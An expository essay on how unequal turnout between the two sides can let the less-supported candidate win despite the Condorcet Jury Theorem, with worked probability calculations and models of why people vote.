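# The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Voter Turnout: How Unequal Abstention Can Elect the Minority Candidate

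## What does the jury theorem claim, and where does it assume that everyone votes?

The Condorcet Jury Theorem concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is better. It assumes that each voter, independently of the others, is more likely than not to favour the better option. A majority vote is then more reliable than a single voter, and the chance of a wrong result shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785, and political theorists have since used it to argue that democracies tend to decide well.

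But people's opinions affect the result only if they vote, and in real elections a large part of the electorate stays at home. If the better candidate's supporters stay at home more often than the other side's, the worse candidate can win. In that case, a larger electorate with the same turnout rates makes the wrong result more certain.

### Condorcet's calculation

Condorcet wrote his *Essai*, a treatise of nearly 500 pages on probability and majority decisions, for his late friend Turgot, who had believed that the moral and political sciences could be as certain as physics. Condorcet also had a political reason to calculate the probabilities. According to the Condorcet scholar Keith Baker, whose account Urken relays in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, he thought it rational for a person to accept the authority of the state only if the community was more likely to judge correctly than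 she was by herself.

The opening case of the *Essai* has an odd number of voters, each of whom decides correctly with the same probability v (for *vérité*) and wrongly with probability e (for *erreur*). Condorcet showed that if v exceeds e, the probability that more than half of them decide correctly approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

Modern authors use other letters. Call the better candidate A and the other one B. Let N be the number of people in the electorate (odd, to rule out ties), and let p, the support share, be the probability that a randomly drawn member of the electorate favours A. If all N vote, the probability that A wins is

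$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k people favour A, and the sum runs from a bare majority up to unanimity. With three voters and p = 0.55, the two terms are 0.4084 for a two-to-one result and 0.1664 for a unanimous one. The majority is therefore right with probability about 0.575, slightly higher than a single voter's 0.55.

Why does adding people help? Suppose that two more voters join. They can change the result only if the first N were one vote apart and both newcomers take the trailing side. Sometimes this turns a narrow defeat for A into a win, and sometimes a narrow win into a defeat, but the first is more likely than the second in the ratio of p to 1 − p. The net gain is

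$$P_{N+2}-P_N = \binom{N}{(N+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(N+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

Condorcet himself added up the infinite series of gains from this step and found that, for p above one half, their sum is 1 − p.

The usual proof today is shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sketches it using the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. The share of voters who favour A is such an average, so it settles near p. If p is above one half, the share will be too, and A wins.

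How fast this happens depends on how widely the share scatters around p. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With p = 0.55, the expected share lies 0.05 above the halfway line. For 101 voters the standard deviation is also about 0.05, so A loses when the share comes in roughly one standard deviation low, which happens about one time in six. For 1,001 voters it is 0.016, and A loses only if the share comes in more than three standard deviations low. Here is the probability that A wins for several values of p, if everyone votes:

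| Support share p | 1 voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

The top row mirrors the third. When p is below one half, every "gain" in the formula above is negative, and a large electorate is almost sure to choose B. When p is exactly one half, the size of the electorate makes no difference. In the 0.51 row, the probability of choosing A approaches its limit slowly, and it takes about ten thousand voters to reach 0.98.

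So increasing the number of voters amplifies their lean in either direction. Condorcet understood this about competence. According to Urken, he repeated throughout the *Essai* that how enlightened the voters are matters more than any other feature of a vote.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The result rests on five assumptions:

- There are two options, and a simple majority decides between them.
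- People form their opinions independently of one another.
- Each person is competent, meaning that she favours the better option with probability above one half (in Condorcet's version, the same probability for everyone).
- People vote sincerely, for the option they think better.
- Everyone takes part.

Critics have mostly challenged the assumptions of independence and competence. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another at the moment of voting, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their votes can still be correlated because they rely on the same witnesses or background beliefs. A misleading piece of evidence then misleads many of them at once. One repair is to require only that votes be independent given the shared evidence. But competence must then also hold for each possible body of evidence, and it presumably fails whenever the evidence is misleading.

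What survives is a weaker theorem. If the shared evidence points the right way in, say, 80 percent of cases and the wrong way in the other 20, a very large electorate is right about 80 percent of the time and no better. The encyclopedia's verdict is that the infallibility of huge electorates is untenable, while the milder claim, that larger bodies are more reliable than smaller ones, can be defended. (Equal competence matters less for the limit. It is enough that people are competent on average, though in that case adding voters need not help at every step.)

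The sincerity assumption can also fail, because voters who share a goal sometimes have reason to vote against their own information. Of the five assumptions, participation is the easiest to overlook. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, say the theorem implicitly assumes that everyone votes, or at least that whether a person votes is unrelated to which candidate they prefer.

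### Two meanings of "better"

Whether a result counts as a failure of the theorem depends on what "better" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of presidential elections, where voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

On the first reading, A is objectively correct, just as "guilty" is the correct verdict on someone who committed the crime. The support share p measures how well people recognise the right answer. The theorem's conclusion fails if the wrong candidate wins, whether because of poor judgement, shared bad evidence or uneven turnout.

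On the second reading A is simply the candidate whom most of the electorate prefers. Nobody's preference is a mistake, and p measures popularity. Failure means that B wins although most of the electorate would rather have A. With two candidates, sincere votes and an honest count, this cannot happen if everyone votes. (The model does leave room for luck. It treats preferences as random draws, so a small electorate may happen to contain more supporters of B even when p is above one half. In a large electorate this almost never happens.)

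The usual objections to the theorem are much weaker on this second reading. If a misleading newspaper story leads most of the electorate to prefer B, then B's victory is not a failure. Abstention is almost the only remaining reason the candidate most people prefer could lose.

A dispute about Rousseau shows why abstention matters so much here. Rousseau held that the general will can never err, and several theorists have used the jury theorem to make sense of that claim. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues against them. For Rousseau, the majority's opinion constitutes the content of the general will and is not just strong evidence of it, so there is no independent standard by which the majority could be right or wrong.

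At full turnout, the same objection would largely defeat the preference reading, since the vote would match the majority's preference by definition. The objection doesn't apply when turnout is partial, because the standard is what the whole electorate prefers, while the vote records only what the people who turned out prefer, and the two can differ.

Condorcet was mainly concerned with truth. In a passage quoted in Peyre's *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*, he wrote that early societies adopted majority rule to keep the peace, not to avoid error. Authority had to lie where force lay, so the smaller number gave way to the greater. "Among us", he went on, those who control public force have an interest in using it only to uphold decisions that conform to the truth. But Urken notes that a vote in Condorcet's scheme can express a preference, a judgement or both, and that Condorcet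 never clearly defined how the two are related.

The same election can be a success on one reading and a failure on the other. Suppose that only 45 percent of a large electorate favours the objectively better candidate. If everyone votes, that candidate loses, which is a failure on the first reading and a success on the second. If turnout is uneven enough for the 45 percent to win, the result is a success on the first reading and a failure on the second. The arithmetic is the same on both readings. Meir and Ghalme let A be better by any criterion fixed in advance and treat each person's preference as the toss of a coin biased towards A.

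### From opinions to ballots

The sum for $P_N$ runs over the opinions of N people. Anyone who uses it to predict an election counts each opinion as a ballot. That is harmless for a jury, where every juror has to vote, but in a national electorate not everyone who has an opinion casts a ballot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the "group", which takes part in the decision, from the "population", the larger set from which its members come. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about the group. A large group will reliably elect whichever candidate its members lean towards, and the top row of the table shows a case where they lean towards B. But the population's lean doesn't guarantee that the group leans the same way.

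Condorcet considered at least one kind of non-voter. In the tenth of the eleven hypotheses in the first part of the *Essai*, voters may vote for a proposition, vote against it, or declare that they do not think they are well enough informed to decide. These are members of an assembly who abstain for lack of knowledge, unlike a citizen who skips an election because the polling station is far away.

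In the third part he also discussed people "who have not directly participated" in a decision. According to Urken, he wanted to know how certain a decision must be before such people are obliged to accept it. This question concerns people under an assembly's authority and has little to do with turnout.

The strong form of the participation assumption, that everyone votes, is false of most elections. Meir and Ghalme put turnout in US presidential elections at around 52 to 62 percent over a period of ninety years. Fortunately for the theorem, the weak form is enough. Let r_A be the turnout rate of A's supporters, the fraction of them who actually vote, and r_B the turnout rate of B's supporters. If the decision to vote is independent of the candidate a person favours, both rates equal some common rate r, and the share of A's supporters among those who vote is

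$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,r}=p$$

The voters are then a random sample of the electorate. Abstention makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias it. If one person in ten votes in an electorate of 1,001 with p = 0.55, there are about 100 voters, and A wins with probability of about 0.84 instead of 0.999. In an electorate of a million, even a turnout of one in a hundred leaves ten thousand voters, and A's victory is practically certain. The limit holds only if the number of voters keeps growing with the electorate. If only about a hundred people voted however large the electorate was, the probability would stay near 0.84.

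The weak assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because turnout that is uneven in A's favour does not hurt A. This could easily happen on the first reading of "better". Suppose half the electorate guesses and the other half is right 60 percent of the time, which gives p = 0.55 overall. If the guessers stay at home, the share of correct opinions among the voters rises to 0.60. Differential abstention, meaning turnout rates that differ between the two candidates' supporters, threatens the theorem only when B's supporters vote at the higher rate and the gap is large enough to cancel A's lead.

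Whether we should expect the two rates to be equal depends on how people decide to vote. Economists who study turnout start from the individual's costs and benefits. A person's vote affects the result only if it is pivotal, meaning it makes or breaks a tie. Meir and Ghalme define a voter's effective voting cost as the cost of voting minus the satisfaction of doing her duty, divided by the value she places on her candidate's winning. They set negative results to zero. Someone who puts the trouble of voting at 10 euros, the satisfaction of duty at 4 and victory at 200 has an effective cost of (10 − 4)/200 = 0.03, so she votes if she believes her vote has at least a 3 percent chance of being pivotal.

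People whose effective cost is zero are core voters, and they vote whatever that chance is. These definitions allow costs to differ between the two sides. If B has more core voters than A, and hardly anyone else in a large electorate votes, B almost always wins, however popular A is with everyone else.

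## How unequal must turnout be before the minority candidate wins?

The result of an election depends only on how many supporters of each candidate vote, so we can set aside people's reasons for staying home for now and treat the turnout rates r_A and r_B as fixed. Together with the support share p, these rates determine who is likely to win.

### When both sides vote at the same rate

Equal turnout leaves the ballots unbiased, but chance is more likely to change the result when fewer people vote. In a close race with p = 0.51 and 10,000 people, A wins with a probability of about 0.98 if everyone votes and about 0.84 if only a quarter of each side votes.

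The drop occurs because A's expected lead shrinks in proportion to the number of ballots, while the standard deviation of the lead shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. At full turnout, the expected lead is 200 votes, or two standard deviations of 100 votes each. At 25 percent turnout, the expected lead and the standard deviation are both 50 votes, so the expected lead is only one standard deviation.

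Equal turnout at rate r therefore has almost the same effect as shrinking the electorate from N people to rN, so existing tables for full turnout can also be used for partial turnout. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that with p = 0.51 a majority is right with probability 0.688 with 601 voters and 0.636 with 301. These are roughly A's chances in an electorate of 1,000 when turnout is 60 and 30 percent, compared with 0.74 when everyone votes. A larger electorate can always make up for the loss. In the race above, an electorate of 40,000 voting at 25 percent would bring A's chances back to 0.98.

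The one exception arises when opinion splits almost exactly in half. *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2018) studies very large electorates choosing among three candidates. In its first model, each person is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings and votes with the same probability whatever her ranking. At 90 percent turnout, there is an 84 percent chance that the candidate who would beat each rival in a two-way vote among all citizens also does so among those who vote. At 50 percent turnout, the chance is only 62 percent.

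The figures are surprisingly low for abstention that is unrelated to preference, because no candidate has a built-in lead in this model. Whoever is ahead among all citizens is ahead by chance, by a number of votes on the order of √N, and abstention adds noise of the same order however large the electorate is. The calculation rests on a correlation of √r between the full count and the partial one. With two candidates and p equal to one half, this correlation implies that the two counts have the same winner with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π, or 75 percent at half turnout. Even a slight lean toward one candidate is enough to avoid this problem. In an electorate of a million people, half of whom vote, A wins with a probability above 0.99 if p is 0.502.

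### The critical ratio

Now let the two rates differ. On average A receives N·p·r_A ballots and B receives N·(1 − p)·r_B, so A's expected share of the ballots is about

$$q=\frac{p\,r_A}{p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B}$$

A large electorate elects A if q is above one half. This requires p·r_A to exceed (1 − p)·r_B, or

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 55 people in the electorate favour A for every 45 who favour B, the odds for A are 55/45, or about 1.22. Multiplying these odds by the turnout ratio r_A/r_B gives the odds for A among the ballots, and B wins when those are below 1.

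Here are the critical values for four levels of support:

| Support share p | Critical ratio r_A/r_B | Turnout A's side must exceed if B's side votes at 60% | Overall turnout above which B cannot win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.96 | 57.6% | 98% |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 49.1% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 20% | 50% |

A candidate with 51 percent support loses a large election if her supporters' turnout is more than about 4 percent lower than the other side's, but one with 75 percent support can win even if her opponents are almost three times as likely to vote.

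The last column follows from the number of people who support B, about (1 − p)N, which is the most ballots B can get. B needs more than half of all ballots to win, so B can win only if fewer than 2(1 − p)N people vote. With p = 0.60, B cannot win if more than 80 percent of the electorate votes, however large the turnout gap.

People usually describe turnout gaps in percentage points, and in those terms the threshold depends on overall turnout as well. If a fraction r of the whole electorate votes, the two candidates tie when B's supporters vote at a rate higher than A's by

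$$r_B-r_A=\frac{r\,(2p-1)}{2p(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.55, the required turnout gap is about 12 percentage points if 60 percent of the electorate votes, and about 6 points if 30 percent does. A gap of 8 points would therefore change the winner only in the lower-turnout election.

For the same reason, a general rise in turnout does not necessarily help A. Suppose p = 0.55, and 50 percent of A's supporters and 65 percent of B's vote. The ratio is 0.77, so B is ahead. If turnout rises by a fifth on both sides, to 60 and 78 percent, the ratio and A's share of the ballots stay the same. If turnout instead rises by the same number of percentage points on both sides, the ratio improves slowly. At 65 and 80 percent it is 0.81, still slightly too low for A to win, but at 70 and 85 percent A is ahead.

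The condition also applies when less than half the electorate favours the objectively better candidate. With p = 0.45 the critical ratio is 1.22, so A wins a large election if, for example, 54 percent of B's supporters vote and more than 66 percent of A's do.

The second model of Gehrlein and Lepelley gives a rough idea of how often turnout gaps would be large enough to change the winner if they arose at random. For a given overall turnout, it treats all combinations of preferences and participation as equally likely, so some groups of citizens vote at much higher rates than others, in no particular direction. With three candidates, the winner of the two-way votes among all citizens also wins them among the actual voters 95 percent of the time at 90 percent turnout, 73 percent at 60 percent turnout and 46 percent at 30 percent turnout. The two winners match more often at high turnout, which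 makes sense because there is less room for a gap. Real turnout gaps are surely not random in this way, so these figures are not a forecast.

### How size turns against A

The critical ratio determines who wins as the electorate grows without bound. In an electorate of a given size, A's chance of winning also depends on how much the vote difference varies.

Let a = p·r_A be the probability that a randomly drawn person casts a ballot for A, and let b = (1 − p)·r_B be the probability that she casts one for B. She adds 1 to A's lead with probability a, subtracts 1 with probability b, and otherwise leaves it alone. Her average contribution is a − b. The square of her contribution is 1 if she votes and 0 if she doesn't, so its average is a + b. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. For N independent people the means add up, and so do the variances:

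$$\mu=N(a-b),\qquad \sigma^2=N\left[a+b-(a-b)^2\right]$$

Meir and Ghalme reach the same formulas by treating the two vote totals as correlated counts. In a large electorate the lead approximately follows a normal distribution, so A wins with a probability of about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes in less than z standard deviations above its mean. (This counts a tie as half a win.)

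The normal approximation is good even for fairly small electorates. List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to votes among several options, and we can check the approximation against one of their exact results by treating the third option as staying at home. With 1,001 people and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, they found that the first option gets the most votes with probability 0.965. The normal formula gives 0.966. Only about 40 percent of these people vote for A, but that is enough because A just needs more ballots than B.

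In the election with p = 0.55, r_A = 0.50 and r_B = 0.65, a = 0.275 and b = 0.2925, so A gets about 48.5 percent of the ballots. With 1,000 people, A trails by 17.5 votes on average. The standard deviation is about 24 votes, so A still wins with a probability of about 0.23. With 10,000 people, A trails by 175 votes on average with a standard deviation of 75, and the probability falls to 0.01. With 100,000 people, the expected deficit is 1,750 votes, more than seven standard deviations, and A has practically no chance.

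A randomly chosen citizen prefers A with probability 0.55, but at these turnout rates A wins an election among 10,000 such citizens with probability 0.01.

The mathematics is the same as in the original theorem, with q in place of p. At these turnout rates a new ballot is for B with probability 0.515, so additional ballots make A less likely to win, just as additional voters make the correct choice less likely in the original theorem when p is below one half. But here the electorate is as competent as before (or, on the preference reading, A is as popular as before), and only the group that casts ballots leans toward B.

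Near the critical ratio, small changes in turnout matter a great deal, and they matter more in large electorates. Here is the probability that A wins if p = 0.55 and B's supporters vote at 65 percent:

| Turnout of A's supporters | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 52% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 53.2% (critical) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
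| 54% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 65% | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Going from 52 to 54 percent raises A's chance of winning from 0.39 to 0.57 in the smallest electorate and decides the election in the largest.

This near-certainty rests on two assumptions. One is that, given the turnout rates, people decide independently whether to vote. Suppose rain keeps some of A's supporters at home, so they vote at 60 percent on dry days and 50 percent on wet ones, while B's supporters vote at 65 percent in any weather. A wins a large election on a dry day and loses it on a wet day. If one election day in five is wet, A wins about 80 percent of the time, and adding more people doesn't change that. The original theorem is limited in the same way when voters share evidence.

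The other assumption is that the turnout rates stay the same as the electorate grows. If m is A's expected lead as a fraction of the ballots and n is the expected number of ballots, then μ/σ is close to m√n when m is small. If m stays fixed, this product grows without limit and one candidate's chance of winning approaches 1. But turnout might change with the size of the electorate in a way that shrinks m. Meir and Ghalme show that if m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, both candidates keep a real chance of winning however large the electorate is, and if m shrinks faster, each candidate's chance approaches 1/2.

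### Ballots as a self-selected sample

Pollsters have a similar problem, because they want to know what a whole population thinks but hear only from the people who respond. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out exactly how far this can mislead them. One of his starting points was a colleague's question about whether to trust a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate or a self-reported dataset that covers 80 percent of the population.

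For the election, let G be 1 for a person who favours A and 0 for one who favours B, and let R be 1 for a person who votes and 0 for one who stays at home. The average of G over the whole electorate is the true support for A. The average over the voters is A's share of the ballots. Meng's identity for the difference is

$$\bar G_{\text{voters}}-\bar G_{\text{all}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G$$

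Here ρ is the correlation between R and G across the population, f is the fraction of people who respond (or vote), and σ_G is the standard deviation of G, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no opinion.

The proof starts from the voters' average of G, which equals the population average of the product RG divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. By definition, that covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ_G, so dividing by f gives the identity.

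The identity requires no probability assumptions. When p is the actual share of citizens who favour A, it holds exactly for any electorate, even if people copy one another's opinions or go to the polls in groups. It does assume that recorded answers are truthful, which in an election means that people vote for the candidate they favour.

Meng was writing about surveys and large datasets, and applying his identity to ballots is only an illustration. An election chooses someone and does not have to estimate anything. But if it is judged by what the whole electorate thinks, as in the preference reading of the jury theorem, the voters are in effect a self-selected sample.

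In the worked example f is 0.5675, so the second factor is 0.873, and σ_G is 0.497. Meng also gives a formula for converting a gap in response rates into a correlation. A's supporters vote at a rate 15 percentage points lower than B's, so the correlation is about −0.15. Multiplying the three factors gives an error of −0.065, which lowers A's share from 55 percent of the electorate to 48.5 percent of the ballots. For B to win at this level of turnout, the correlation must be more negative than about −0.115.

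The size of the electorate does not appear in the identity, so a larger N does not reduce the error. The random error expected from a properly drawn sample shrinks as the sample grows. Relative to that random error, the error due to self-selection is ρ√(N − 1), which grows with the population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations and warns analysts that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the example, the self-selection error is about 5 standard errors with 1,000 people, 15 with 10,000 and 48 with 100,000.

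Meng also converts a self-selected sample into an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. In the example, the effective sample size for estimating the electorate's support for A is about 58, whether 5,675 people out of 10,000 vote or 56,750 out of 100,000.

The 58 people would be much better at choosing the winner. They would favour A with a probability of about 0.78, compared with 0.01 for the election with 10,000 people. The typical error is the same size in both cases, but the error in a random sample is as likely to favour A as B, while the error from uneven turnout always favours B.

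A correlation of −0.15 looks large next to the ones in polls. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding to a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) found −0.0045 for the 2016 edition of the same survey and −0.0030 for the 2024 edition, which had 60,000 respondents.

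But correlations from polls and elections are hard to compare directly, because the second factor in the identity is much larger for polls. If only 1 percent of a population responds, that factor is about 10, and a correlation of −0.005 lowers a candidate's share from 50 percent to 47.5. With turnout of 57 percent, the same correlation would lower her share by only 0.2 points.

The ratio of response rates is a better basis for comparison. In the 1 percent poll, a correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95 percent of the candidate's supporters respond, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 0.90. In an election with a turnout ratio of 0.90, any candidate with less than about 52.5 percent support would lose. The ratio of 0.77 in the worked example is lower, but the difference is much smaller than the correlations suggest.

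## Why would one candidate's supporters stay home more often?

One candidate's supporters may stay home more often if, on average, they find voting more trouble, feel less duty to vote, care less about the result, or are less likely to affect it. In a large electorate, one vote is so unlikely to affect the result that a self-interested citizen's decision depends almost entirely on how much trouble voting is and how strongly they feel a duty to do it.

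### The calculus of voting

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, assumed that citizens act rationally in politics and vote for the party they expect to benefit them most. But a citizen gains from her own ballot only if it changes which party wins. Let P be the probability that her vote is pivotal, V the value she places on winning, D the satisfaction of doing her duty and C the cost of voting. She votes if

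$$P\,V+D\ge C$$

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added the duty term, D, to this formula in 1968. Downs had treated civic motives as a long-term investment in keeping democracy going. For Riker and Ordeshook, D is the satisfaction people get from voting itself, whoever wins.

Dividing by V turns the condition into P ≥ (C − D)/V, where the right-hand side is the effective voting cost. The turnout rate r_A is therefore the fraction of A's supporters whose effective cost is no higher than P, and likewise for r_B. If P is the same for everyone, a turnout gap can arise only because effective costs are distributed differently on the two sides. (P can also differ somewhat between the sides, which tends to favour the expected loser.)

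The duty term, D, has drawn suspicion because anyone who votes must have had enough of it, which may make voting rational only by definition. In a commentary on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook (2006) answered that hardly anyone makes this complaint about hunger as a reason for entering a restaurant. He also recalled that D was not the original point of the 1968 paper, which was meant to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is.

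His answer works only if we can detect duty separately from voting, as we can detect hunger separately from eating. We can to some extent. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) cites several studies in which people were more likely to vote if others would learn whether they had.

### How often does one vote decide?

Suppose that n other people vote (n even), and that each independently votes for A with a known probability q. Let m = 2q − 1 be A's expected lead as a fraction of the ballots. The probability of a tie is

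$$\binom{n}{n/2}\,[q(1-q)]^{n/2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;(1-m^2)^{n/2}$$

In an exactly even race m is zero, the second factor is 1, and the probability falls in proportion to 1/√n. If m is anything else, the second factor is roughly $e^{-nm^2/2}$ and falls exponentially. (Breaking a tie only turns a coin toss into a win, so strictly it is worth half a victory, but this doesn't affect how fast the probability shrinks.)

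Nobody knows q before an election, however. If a voter's uncertainty about q has a density h, we have to average the tie probability over h. As a function of q, the tie probability is a narrow spike at one half. Both its height and its width are of order 1/√n, and its area is exactly 1/(n + 1). The average is therefore about

$$\Pr(\text{tie})\approx\frac{h(1/2)}{n}$$

Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild derived this kind of result in 1981, and Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, extended it to elections with more options, including abstention. Here is the chance of a tie under three assumptions about q:

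| Other votes cast | q known to be 0.50 | q known to be 0.51 | q equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 190 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10^90 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first two columns show why published estimates have differed so widely. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), compares John Banzhaf's estimate of about 1/√n with Jason Brennan's of roughly 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. Both used the model with a known q. Banzhaf set it to exactly one half, while Brennan's figure follows from a share such as 50.5 percent. Ord objects that Brennan in effect assumes the race is close but not tied, then concludes that a tie is very unlikely. As a counterexample, he cites the Australian state of Victoria, which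 had about 2.5 million voters in 1985, when control of its upper house came down to a single vote in one province.

Ord gives a lower bound on the probability of a tie, assuming only that the probability distribution of A's vote share has a single peak. Then on at least one side of the halfway line, the probabilities never fall as we move towards the centre. That side contains n/2 possible results and has a total probability of at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its probability is at least 2u/n. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, the probability of a tie is at least 1/(5n).

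The bound is weak if the result is almost certain in advance. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives the example of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote in a presidential election and the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 presidential election, using state-by-state forecasts based on the latest polls a week before the election. For each state, the paper multiplied the probability that the state's electoral votes would be needed to win by the probability that its vote would be tied if they were. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and below 1 in a billion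 in some other states, as Kaplow and Kominers note.

A vote is more likely to be pivotal in a smaller election. Kaplow and Kominers cite a study by Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter of the margins in roughly 17,000 elections to the US House of Representatives and 40,000 to state legislatures. Mulligan and Hunter used the frequency of very close results to estimate the chance of a pivotal vote, which they put at about 1 in 89,000 for the House and 1 in 15,000 for the legislatures. Their estimates rely less on modelling assumptions than the others do.

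### The paradox of voting

If a person feels no duty to vote and would pay 10 dollars to avoid the trouble, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election makes voting worthwhile only if her candidate's victory is worth at least 600 million dollars to her. Hardly anyone has that much at stake personally, yet more than half of the electorate usually votes in presidential elections, a puzzle known as the paradox of voting.

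Could so many people stay at home that the remaining votes become worth casting? Up to a point. If nobody else voted, a single ballot would decide the election, so an electorate without core voters will still produce some votes in equilibrium. But it won't produce many. Suppose that effective costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both sides and that the race is exactly even, which is the best case for turnout. If everyone with an effective cost below c votes, there are cN voters, and in equilibrium the chance of a tie must equal c. This gives

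$$c=\left(\frac{2}{\pi N}\right)^{1/3}$$

Turnout is then 8.6 percent in an electorate of 1,000 and 0.86 percent in an electorate of a million.

Core voters reduce everyone else's incentive to vote because their number grows in proportion to N, which by itself pushes the chance of a tie towards zero. Any effective cost above zero will exceed that chance once the electorate is large enough. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, found that turnout can be substantial in equilibrium, even with fairly high costs, if voters know one another's preferences and costs. If voters are uncertain about these, only people with a negligible or negative net cost of voting take part in a large election.

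Uncertainty about the candidates' popularity slows this collapse, because the chance of being pivotal then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, far more slowly than exponentially. The collapse still happens as long as each person's effective cost of voting stays fixed. Voters who overrate their chance of being pivotal may behave quite differently.

### How core voters decide the election

Meir and Ghalme call an equilibrium trivial if only core voters take part, so the candidate with more core supporters wins. They show that large electorates have only trivial equilibria if there are any core voters and the perceived chance of being pivotal goes to zero as the electorate grows, even in an expected tie.

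Suppose that 60 percent of a million people favour A, and that 4 percent of A's supporters and 8 percent of B's are core voters. Everyone else's effective cost is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A then has about 24,000 core voters and B about 32,000. If only they vote, the chance of a tie is below 1 in 10^200, so practically nobody else has a reason to vote. B's expected lead of 8,000 votes is more than 30 standard deviations, so B is almost certain to win.

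A has 576,000 other supporters, and a small fraction of them could reverse the result. For the two sides to be evenly matched, everyone with an effective cost of up to about 0.04 would have to vote, bringing the total to about 92,000 ballots. But even then, the chance of an exact tie would be only about 0.003, so most of these people would do better to stay home.

In a small electorate, enough of A's other supporters vote to make A the likely winner. With 1,000 people and the same percentages, there are only about 56 core voters, and the chance of a tie is high enough to attract others. More of these additional voters favour A than B because A has more supporters. In equilibrium about 12 percent of the electorate votes, and A wins with a probability of about 0.7 (if people value making or breaking a tie as much as a full win). With 10,000 people, almost nobody outside the core votes, and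 A's chance of winning is below 0.001. Under Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, a larger electorate makes A more likely to win.

Core voters endanger the majority only if their views are unrepresentative. *Strategic participation and the median voter result* (Sunding, 1994) shows that if voters can have even slightly negative voting costs, the median proposal beats or ties every other in a large enough electorate. This helps the majority if people with negative costs hold much the same views as everyone else. If they don't, the outcome depends on the median view among those who vote rather than in the whole electorate.

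### Does concern for others remove the paradox?

The paradox assumes that V doesn't grow with the electorate. This is reasonable for a selfish voter, but a voter who cares about her fellow citizens values a better government more if it governs more people. V is then proportional to the population, and the effective cost falls like 1/N. If the candidates' popularity is uncertain, the chance of being pivotal falls at the same rate, so voting can remain worthwhile in an electorate of any size. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) presents a model of this kind in which turnout stays substantial even though voters feel no duty to vote.

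Very little altruism is enough to make voting worthwhile. Myatt imagines a voter in a population of five million who believes that her candidate would make every citizen $250 a year better off for five years. If she values a dollar for someone else at one ten-thousandth of a dollar for herself, victory is worth $625,000 to her. If voting costs her $5, she will vote as long as her chance of changing the result is at least 1 in 125,000. In Myatt's model, if everyone is as willing to vote as she is and polls narrow the leader's support to a range of five percentage points, about half of the electorate votes. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, similarly argues that voting can be rational if the average social benefit of the better candidate is at least twice the individual cost of voting and the chance of a decisive vote is not too small.

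These arguments show that voting to change the result can be rational, but they may not explain actual turnout. If altruists responded to their chance of being pivotal, far fewer of them would vote in safe states. In 2008 that chance differed between states by a factor of more than 100, but according to Kaplow and Kominers, turnout differed far less than this would predict. Closer races seem to attract somewhat more voters, but they also bring more publicity and heavier campaigning, which could produce the same effect. Gelman defends voting in close, high-stakes elections as rational, but he does not think people vote because of this kind of calculation.

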